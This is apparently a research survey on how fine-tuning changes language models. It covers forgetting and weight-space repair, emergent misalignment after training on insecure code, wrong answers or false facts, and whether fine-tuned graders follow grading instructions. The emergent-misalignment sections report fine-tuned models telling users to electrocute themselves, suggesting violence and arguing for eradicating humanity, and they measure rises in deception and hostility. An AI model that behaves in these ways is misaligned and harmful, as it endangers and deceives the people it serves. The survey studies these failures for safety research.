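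So the facts had survived almost intact. The experiment doesn't show that a little retraining restores access to them, because it retrained on half the old questions, which is a large set. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes separating spurious from true forgetting by how much retraining is needed to reverse it. Spurious forgetting often reverses with 50 to 100 samples and one to three passes, whereas true forgetting needs extensive retraining on full datasets. The refusal experiment used only ten samples but ten passes, so it fits the spurious category only loosely, and the biography experiment doesn't test the distinction.

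Zheng and colleagues also tried to recover the old answers without old data, by subtracting the weight changes made during part of the training on new people. This worked poorly, even though the model still had nearly all the facts. Accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 23% when accuracy on the new ones was kept above 99%, and to 31% when it was allowed to fall to 96%.

### Repair from the weights alone

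Abro and Tahir (2026) had more success with an edit of this kind in *Spectral Unforgetting*. Their method, DG-Hard, needs the original and fine-tuned weights but no data or training. For each weight matrix, it computes the change $\Delta = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$ and uses singular value decomposition to split it into directions ranked by strength. It keeps the directions stronger than a threshold (for a square matrix, about 2.86 times the median strength) and discards the rest as noise left over from training. It then adds the directions it kept to the original matrix.

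They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven tasks and ran nine other benchmarks on each result, which gave 126 comparisons. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least three points in 30 of them and raised it by at least three in 55. For the 30 losses, they define the share recovered as

$$\frac{s_{\text{repaired}} - s_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{fine-tuned}}}.$$

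The average was 80.9%, and the models kept about 97% of their accuracy on the tasks they had been trained for. The cases behind that average differed widely, however. The table lists some of them, with the share recovered calculated from the published scores.

| Model and training task | Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical questions | GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 88% |
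| Qwen, resolving pronouns | ARC-Challenge (science) | 86.4% | 63.1% | 74.2% | 47% |
| Qwen, choosing answers from Wikipedia | MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% | 29% |
| Qwen, resolving pronouns | Refusal of harmful requests | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% | 90% |
| Llama, resolving pronouns | Refusal of harmful requests | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 68% |

The first row suggests that medical training didn't permanently destroy the model's mathematical ability. But the repair restores part of the original weights, so it can't show that the fine-tuned model still had the ability by itself. It does show that the weight changes that taught the new task are largely separable from those that did the damage. The choice of directions may not matter much. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76.3% of the losses, which is within the margin of error of the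 repair's result, although it kept less of what fine-tuning had improved.

The study also provides little evidence about repairing instruction following, because Qwen started with an IFEval score of only 34.6% and several of the fine-tuning tasks raised it. After training on yes-or-no reading questions, the score was 74.4%.

### Where recovery fails or stays partial

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation for why some losses reverse and others don't. They pretrained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. The answers for group A came from one half of a list (of cities, for example), and the answers for group B came from the other half. Then they fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Its recall of facts about A collapsed early, partly returned as it learned the new facts,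 and then slowly declined. The facts about A never reappeared in training, so the ones it recalled again must have survived the collapse.

For each old fact $a$, the team split the change in the model's output scores after $t$ steps into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t).$$

The common part $c(t)$ is the average change over all the old facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to one fact. Early in training, every new example pushes the model towards the same half of the list, and because the questions resemble each other, the old facts move too. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from the fact-specific changes. Palit and colleagues regard this decline as the real forgetting.

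They then trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tested it on real facts it could already recall. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, then recovered without intervention as training continued. When the new facts matched real products with their makers, recall never recovered, even after the model had learned every new fact. They suggest that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight change restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A loss that persists through further training can therefore be mostly displacement.

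This result is in tension with DG-Hard. Palit and colleagues recover old facts by removing the strongest direction of the weight change, whereas Abro and Tahir keep the strongest directions and remove the weak ones. The teams trained on different material and tested different abilities, so each may be right about its own setting. Together, their results don't establish a general rule for which part of a weight change causes the damage.

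Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long displaced abilities last. They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of those expansions. The models soon produced almost none of the dropped expansions, which had made up half of the total. But when a dropped expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still treated it internally as equivalent to the others and predicted the continuation correctly. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

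The two times also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$, the size of each training step:

$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erase}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before the model stops writing the dropped expansions, but quadruples the number before it can no longer read them. The loss of reading ability comes from random drift in the weights, which continues after the visible behaviour has settled. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their original values delays or prevents this loss, while weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights, speeds it up. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between the two losses in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

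On this evidence, the displacement view holds best for short training runs. Training a grader or classifier long after its labels are correct may destroy abilities that a shorter run would only have hidden. This is an extrapolation, because both studies tracked facts, grammar or language, and neither tracked a chat model's instruction following or persona over a very long run.

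## When does narrow training change the model's character?

Narrow training on correct, harmless answers usually leaves a chat model about as well-behaved as before, even if its instruction following suffers. Training on bad answers can make a model hostile or dishonest on subjects that don't appear in the examples, while its instruction-following scores barely change. The evidence is mostly indirect for the many auxiliary models that learn from only labels or scores.

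### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity.

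In the usual test, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

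In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models and reported average alignment scores on the eight questions. They also trained each model on secure code as a control.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
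| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly the same in both cases, so something about the situation must have changed the model's character, most likely the apparent reason for writing insecure code. *The persona selection model* would predict this, since a teacher who supplies a flawed example on request is not a malicious character.

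The control doesn't work equally well in every model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after Nadaf trained it on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, the reverse of the expected result. A finer measurement, based on the probabilities of fixed answers, did show the expected difference. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the first step on the teaching version, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets had in common.

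### Which internal features rise and fall

Insecure code turned out to be a fairly weak trigger for broad misalignment. A team at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one to each question (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and training on the correct answers did not. In the four fields with a full breakdown, 56% to 71% of answers were misaligned, compared with 20% for insecure code.

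The team then looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one to see which affected its behaviour.

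Wang and colleagues called the feature with the strongest effect the toxic persona feature because, in ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they steered the original GPT-4o towards it, 57% of the model's answers were misaligned. Steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the bad behaviour. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature also rose more in every model trained on wrong answers than in any model trained on correct ones. In mixed datasets, it rose when only 5% of the answers were bad, a level at which the behavioural test detected nothing.

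OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Many of the features that affected behaviour were related to answering questions or giving advice. The feature that fell most was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and on the kind of clear, neutral explanation that ChatGPT tends to write. Using steering to restore this feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models and left their answers coherent.

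The reverse, pushing the helpful-assistant features down in the original model, was much less effective and often did little to make it misaligned. This suggests that a model can lose some of what makes it an assistant without becoming malicious. That may be closer to what happens in a classifier or grader trained on correct labels.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful advice, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while features for refusal, empathy and assistant identity fell. The models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 0% to 0.42% after training on good advice in the same fields.

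The change is easy to reverse, at least on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This resembles the quick return of refusals that Zheng and colleagues observed, and suggests that fine-tuning had displaced the assistant's character rather than erased it. On a wider set of tests, however, some of the bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

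### Removing the persona during training

The feature comparisons started from models that were already misaligned. To find out whether the relevant structure existed beforehand, Nadaf extracted it from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any further training. The model was given the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the speaker's description. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated fields and kept the four strongest directions from each. The resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

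Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. At three layers, every forward pass removed the part of the activation vector $h$ that lay in the subspace:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the subspace's directions. The removal stopped before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without access to those directions. Other versions of the experiment removed the subspace only after training, filtered it out of the gradient, or added its leading direction to a model with no fine-tuning at all.

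| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no intervention, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning, while the model writes | About a third fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Filter it out of the gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |
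| Add it to the untouched model | 45.4% | 0% with a random direction |

The 45.4% figure came from an addition 30% as long as a typical activation vector, the strongest that still left nearly all the answers coherent. An addition of 20% produced misaligned answers only 5.6% of the time, and at 50% fewer than one answer in twenty was coherent.

Training could still produce the misaligned character when the gradient filter blocked weight changes along the subspace, so the weight changes that install the character need not point in the same directions as the activations that express it. Restricting weight changes along a known persona direction may therefore do nothing to protect a model's character. The filtered runs trained fewer weight matrices than the others, so each result is comparable only with its own control.

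The intervention behind the zero in the first row prevented the narrow change as well as the broad one. In the appendix on the trained task, the model behaved as a reckless financial adviser on 90.2% of questions in that field without the intervention and on 0.0% with it. This loss exceeded the five-point limit Nadaf had set in advance.

Even that result is hard to interpret, because the judge's alignment score determines both figures. Anything that raises alignment everywhere will make a model trained on bad advice seem to have lost its task, and a model trained on good advice seem to have kept it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the two changes are separable. It also can't rule out that the intervention removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, because Nadaf didn't test for this.

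Nadaf only partly answers two other objections. The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis, so removing it might have disturbed the assistant, but the result was the same after Nadaf took out the overlap. The random subspace had the same number of directions as the one removed, but the model probably uses a random direction much less than one extracted from its own behaviour. The study still gives good evidence that misalignment in this one model depends on directions that existed before the harmful training. It is unknown whether they came from pretraining or from the model's assistant training.

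### Character can change while competence holds

Most persona accounts describe emergent misalignment as a switch from one character to another. Costa and Vicente propose that the model also gets worse at representing characters in general, which they call persona-model collapse. They asked each model to play 100 people. As each person, the model answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

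Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made its answers more extreme and less consistent. It chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of person and question, its ten answers spanned at least four points after training on insecure code, compared with two combinations after secure code and none before fine-tuning. A personality questionnaire gave similar results. In Qwen3-235B, training on insecure code also made the activations for 1,000 personas vary along fewer directions.

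Fine-tuning caused no detectable loss of general competence in any of the four models on a sample of 228 MMLU questions, and every fine-tuned version answered each question with a valid letter. Costa and Vicente also gave GPT-4o a table that matched letters to numbers and asked for the number next to a given letter. All three versions answered correctly 300 times out of 300. So the odd questionnaire answers did not come from a failure to understand the task or the rating scale.

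Copying a number from a table is a very easy test of instruction following, however. Domingues and colleagues used a harder one, running IFEval on eight models after training on each of thirteen harmful datasets. The average score across models changed by between −3.6 and +1.8 points, depending on the dataset. The fact-trained models that Shi and colleagues studied lost 45 points on IFEval after training on harmless answers. The settings differed, and Domingues and colleagues used LoRA with a low learning rate, which probably limited the damage. Even so, the two results show that a good IFEval score is not evidence that a model has kept its character.

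### Competing explanations

Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested and list three families of explanation:

- Fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains.
- The model responds to the intent or context that the training data implies, as the security-course control suggests.
- The cause lies in the training process itself. For example, becoming broadly misaligned may be an easier solution for the optimiser to find than becoming misaligned in one field only.

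They point out that supporters of each explanation have tested it on a different mix of data, models and settings, so the results can't show which explanation is right. The explanations are also partly compatible, since an implied intent could select the persona, and an existing persona could make the broad solution easy to find.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add forgetting as a possible cause. Fine-tuning might weaken the effects of safety training and let behaviour from pretraining return. In support of this, the fine-tuned models tended to behave worst on questions where the pretrained model also behaved badly. But the correlation was only about 0.3, and the fine-tuned models' scores usually differed from the pretrained model's, so this was not a simple return to the earlier state. Misalignment also generally grew as the model fitted its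 training data more closely. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce a clearly better-behaved model that fitted the data equally well.

Forgetting alone can't easily explain why training on incorrect answers produces far more misalignment than a similar amount of training on correct answers to the same questions. The persona explanation handles this better, but it has trouble explaining a result from Vetter and colleagues. They found the human-written web documents that most strongly activated the misaligned persona features, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. It may matter that the bad content appears as the assistant's own answer, although the experiment can't separate this from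 the effect of model-written phrasing.

### What harmless training does

The same benchmark offers the best estimate of how far character shifts after harmless training. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items and leaves out items on the subject of the training data. For behaviour $b$, the shift is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)},$$

where $r_b(M)$ is the rate of that behaviour in the original model and $r_b(M')$ the rate after fine-tuning. If a model deceives in 20% of cases before training and 40% after, the shift is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. A negative shift means that the model improved.

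Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on good answers for each harmful dataset. All but one of the controls used the same prompts as the corresponding harmful dataset. The table gives the average shifts.

| Behaviour | After harmful answers | After good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 |
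| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Average | 0.233 | −0.023 |

Only one of the 104 controls had a large shift. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart.

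Susceptibility to the harmful data ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models in the group, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B (0.079), were much less susceptible than Ministral-3-14B. However, in 48 of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, the LoRA adapter left the part that moves information between tokens unchanged, so the training may have influenced this model less than the others. It is therefore too early to conclude that newer models resist this kind of training.

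A model's character can change even when its shift on these eight behaviours is near zero. The benchmark measures harmful conduct, so it would miss a model that had become curt or had lost its usual way of describing itself. Costa and Vicente's models kept most or all of their alignment scores after training on secure code, though the two Qwen models lost 5 to 11 points. Across the secure-code models, the consistency of role-play answers fell by an average of 60%, compared with 75% after training on insecure code.

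Who wrote the harmless answers may matter too. Chat models wrote the good answers in the controls used by Wang and colleagues and by Vetter and colleagues, so the training data still sounded like an assistant. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on harmless human-written data, and after five to ten steps it became mildly incoherent and mildly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. The near-zero averages therefore apply best to training data that resembles a good assistant's answers. A developer who trains on terse notes by human experts has less reason to rely on those averages.

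### Training a model against its own beliefs

Data that looks harmless can also change a model's character. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. In trivia, for example, the Eiffel Tower was in Madrid at the lowest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest. For models trained on the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. Models trained on correct answers stayed at the original model's rate, and general ability changed little.

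Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between what the model says and what it believes. After training, the model wrote wrong answers, but when it had to choose between a wrong answer and the true one, its probabilities still favoured the truth. Very wrong answers are also stronger evidence of a dishonest or mocking speaker, however, so the persona explanation would predict much the same trend. The comparison by Wang and colleagues also points slightly the other way, as subtly wrong advice caused a little more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. (Part of that difference may come from scoring, because they counted absurd or satirical replies as incoherent and not as misaligned.)

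A second experiment separates belief from wrongness more effectively. The team chose 12 facts about events and trained models to state a false version of each. To measure what a model believed afterwards, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and scores how true a statement seems to the model. The surviving belief in the true fact was

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

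where $\bar{s}$ is the average probe score for true or false statements about the fact and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores on unrelated text. All the models stated the false version when asked, but those with a higher $m$ were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96, leaving out one fact about Pluto that didn't fit.

The prompt used to generate the training answers also affected misalignment. In one version, the team prompted the model writing the answers to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. In the other, the prompt described a world in which the fact was true. The team removed both prompts before fine-tuning. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the fine-tuned model came to believe the new fact more fully.

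Screening the data before training did not show which of the two false versions would do more harm. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. The team also tried persona vectors, which are persona directions for named traits such as dishonesty. Chen and colleagues had proposed them in 2025 as a way to screen training data. On these, the false datasets scored as more dishonest than the true ones, but the two false versions had similar scores.

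### When the training answer is only a label or a score

None of the experiments described so far trained a model on bare labels and then tested its character, so any conclusions from them about classifiers and graders are inferences.

If the persona account is right, training on correct labels should change the model's character little, because labels contain almost no information about the speaker. The matched controls partly support this, because models trained on correct answers rarely became misaligned. But most of those answers were full replies, which gave the models practice at responding as an assistant. Labels don't give that practice, so the controls can't show that a label-trained model would keep its usual tone or self-description.

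Training on short answers can still cause misalignment. The false trivia answers did so even though each was a single short sentence. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, giving OpenAI o3-mini only a numerical reward for wrong answers. The model still wrote full answers and the reward only selected among them, so this differs from training a model to output a score. But it shows that a very simple training signal can be enough to bring out a persona.

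The closest evidence comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice economic decisions. The right answer was always the letter of the riskier option, and the examples never described the model as fond of risk. Yet when asked about itself afterwards, the model used words such as "bold", while a version trained to choose the safer option called itself cautious.

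Those letters were choices, though, and choices reveal preferences in a way that labeling whether a post contains a phone number does not. Many auxiliary tasks are somewhere in between. For example, picking the better of two replies expresses a preference, and so does marking essays harshly or leniently. If the multiple-choice result carries over, models trained for these tasks are more likely to change how they describe themselves than models trained to report plain facts about a text.

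Training on labels that contradict the model's own judgments is a separate risk. A developer might train a classifier to mark as safe some material that the original model would judge dangerous, or train a grader on an answer key with errors. The results on false facts suggest that such labels could do more harm than correct ones, especially if the model learns to produce them without changing its judgments. A policy written into each prompt might reduce the conflict by supplying an innocent reason for the label, much as the security course did for the insecure code. Testing these predictions would require questions unrelated to the labelling task, since accuracy on the labels would look the same whether or not the predictions were right.

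## Can a fine-tuned grader still be told how to grade?

The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuned graders can only partly be told how to grade. Prompts tend to affect them much less than they affect untuned chat models. This protects them from badly worded instructions, but it may also stop them from following a teacher who has good reason to change the marking rules. The most thorough study of tuned graders clearly shows the protection but does not settle whether they would follow such a change.

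### Four early judges

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four models that other teams had fine-tuned to judge chatbot answers. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers to the same question, Prometheus scores a single answer, and Auto-J does both. Huang and colleagues ran each judge on all four judges' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. The first three columns below give agreement with the reference verdicts, and the last gives correlation with the reference scores.

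| Judge | JudgeLM's test (compare) | PandaLM's test (compare) | Auto-J's test (compare) | Prometheus's test (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Each judge did well in the format it had learned, and Prometheus beat GPT-4 in its own. Prometheus did very poorly when asked to compare two answers, but it improved when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 54.2% on JudgeLM's test and from 16.2% to 47.8% on Auto-J's. So Prometheus could still judge answers to some extent, but the unfamiliar format made it less accurate.

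The team also asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Both kept to their trained output format and produced no reasoning first, and their accuracy changed by less than one point. GPT-3.5 followed the same request and gained 2.7 points on one test and 5.6 on the other. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. This drop is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

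In another experiment, the judges Auto-J and Prometheus checked answers for factual errors or toxicity, once with their original prompt and once with a prompt that told them which of these to look for. Across four tests, the more specific prompt lowered Auto-J's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points and Prometheus's by 1.0 to 4.1. Huang and colleagues concluded that both models had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

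One of the paper's results doesn't fit that conclusion. On SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two answers, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.77% to 86.88%. But this exception is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench as 72.76%.

The word "lost" also goes beyond the evidence. The team compared the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not with the models the judges were made from, so the results don't show how well those models would have followed the same prompts. PandaLM started from LLaMA, a base model that probably had little ability to follow instructions in the first place. A loss is more plausible for the other three, which started from chat models.

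Huang and colleagues have better evidence for a related claim, that a fine-tuned judge works much like an ordinary classifier. They trained three new judges on the same data. One was the chat model Vicuna writing its verdict as text, another was Vicuna with a scoring layer in place of text output, and the last was DeBERTa, a much smaller model that only classifies. On JudgeLM's test they reached 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. The ability to write text added almost nothing. (DeBERTa did fall well behind on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the texts there were too long for it.)

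Newer judges don't clearly do better. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had judges rank several answers by how well each followed its instructions. Three text-writing judges trained for evaluation had rank correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07 with the human-checked ranking. Among general models, Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.05, Qwen-3-32B 0.13 and Gemini-3-Flash 0.51. This again compares different models, not the same model before and after training.

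### A preamble that broke most untuned graders

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested the same models before and after fine-tuning. They used two university exams, one in computer vision (570 students, maximum 35 points) and one in machine learning (1,038 students, maximum about 65 points). Two human graders had marked every submission, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points in the first exam and 5.13 in the second.

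For each question, a model received the marking scheme, a reference solution and the student's code, and returned a score with a short explanation. The prompt began with a preamble describing the grader. The neutral preamble described a strict but fair teaching assistant. The "strict grader" preamble described a harsh teaching assistant, and its instructions were to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work and: "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

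The team measured each model's error as the average gap between its total for a student and the mean of the two human graders' totals. On the computer vision exam, the strict preamble pushed 14 of 17 open models to an error of at least eight points, about three times the gap between two human graders. Of these, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave zero to all or nearly all students, and GLM-4-9B awarded 0.56 points on average. Model size didn't predict how much the preamble hurt accuracy.

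The harm came from the two sentences about withholding credit, not from the word "harsh". When the researchers changed "harsh" to "fair" and kept those two sentences, Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25 points. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models tested stop grading.

These models graded far more harshly than the ban on partial credit required. The ban contradicts a marking scheme that awards points item by item, and a grader who obeyed it would have to fail some students. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 0 out of 12 to an answer that both humans had given full marks, even though its own explanation listed partial credit worth 10 points.

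The closed models responded more sensibly to the preambles. GPT-5.5's totals were 1.65 points below the human average with the neutral preamble, 4.25 below with the strict one and 1.13 above with a lenient one, roughly as expected from a grader that takes the preamble into account and still follows the marking scheme.

On the machine-learning exam, the strict preamble made ten of the 17 open models less accurate and the other seven more accurate. Most of the models had marked that exam too generously, so stricter marking cancelled part of their error. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model followed the preamble.

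Rewriting the prompt did little to repair the damage. Habibullah and colleagues tried grading each item of the marking scheme in a separate call, but three of the four models still failed. They also had each model grade once with the strict preamble and once with the neutral one, then reconcile the two results in a third call. This restored accuracy, but only to roughly the level reached with the neutral preamble alone, and it took three calls instead of one.

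### What 3,900 marked answers changed

The team then used LoRA to fine-tune five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Each example was one student's answer to one question, and the target was the average of the two human marks. They trained one adapter per exam for each model, plus a pooled adapter on about 3,900 examples from both exams. They tested all the adapters on answers from students whose work was not in the training data.

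The table gives the errors on the computer vision exam, in points out of 35, before and after training with the pooled adapter.

| Model | Untuned, neutral | Untuned, strict | Tuned, neutral | Tuned, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.60 | 12.00 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.06 | 23.81 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.76 | 17.28 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.29 | 10.10 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
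| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.99 | 25.28 | 2.01 | 1.96 |

The researchers also tried two less harsh preambles and ran all three on both exams. The largest increase in error was nearly 20 points for an untuned model and 0.32 points for a tuned one. When the training targets also included an item-by-item breakdown written by a Gemini model, the largest increase was 0.62 points.

An error of under two points looks better than the 2.83 points by which the two humans differed on these test students, but the comparison flatters the model. The average of two graders is an easier target than either grader alone, because some of their individual quirks cancel out. Habibullah and colleagues therefore treated the model as a third grader. If $a_i$ is the model's total for student $i$ and $g_{1,i}$ and $g_{2,i}$ are the human totals, then

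$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|a_i - g_{1,i}| + |a_i - g_{2,i}|\big) - |g_{1,i} - g_{2,i}|.$$

Suppose the humans give 24 and 28 and the model gives 27. The model's score is 3 points from one human score and 1 from the other, an average of 2. The human scores are 4 points apart, so $d_i$ is 2 − 4 = −2. If both humans give 26 and the model gives 27, $d_i$ is +1. A negative average $d_i$ means that the model's scores differ from the humans' scores less than the humans' scores differ from each other, on average.

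Before fine-tuning, all five models were significantly worse than a human grader on both exams. With the pooled adapter, nine of the ten combinations of model and exam were significantly better than a human grader, though two of these barely reached significance. The tenth, Llama-3.1-8B on the computer vision exam, was on a par with a human. "Better" here means more consistent with other graders, not more correct. The test also favours totals that fall between the two human totals, since these always give a negative $d_i$.

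Training on one exam also helped with the other. Adapters trained only on the machine-learning exam cut the average error on the computer vision exam from 5.54 to 3.57. Adapters trained only on the computer vision exam cut the average error on the machine-learning exam from 7.95 to 5.36, although Gemma-4-E4B got slightly worse. The exams had different questions, marking schemes and point scales. A model that ignored the marking scheme in the prompt could hardly have known how many points each new question carried, so the tuned models probably still used at least part of the scheme.

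### Robust, or no longer following instructions?

The small effect of the harsh preambles has two possible explanations. The tuned models may have become robust, following the marking scheme even when a preamble contradicts it. Or they may have stopped following grading instructions altogether, and give each answer the mark that similar answers received in training.

The training data fit both readings. Each student's answer to a question appeared once, with one target mark, so the data had no examples of the same answer earning different marks under different instructions, and nothing in it rewarded the models for taking the preamble into account.

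The error can't settle the question either, because the human graders marked each exam once, under its original rules. If a teacher really wanted to abolish partial credit, a grader that followed the instruction would move away from those marks and its error would rise. A low error with the strict preamble shows that the tuned models didn't follow it very far, which may be a success or a failure depending on whether the teacher meant the instruction.

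A model's marks can change even if the size of its error stays the same. With the neutral preamble, the tuned models were too generous by 0.2 to 0.9 points on average. If a model's errors are spread evenly around that average, it could go from 0.9 points too generous to 0.9 too harsh without changing the size of its error. That would be a shift of 1.8 points, not much less than GPT-5.5's 2.6.

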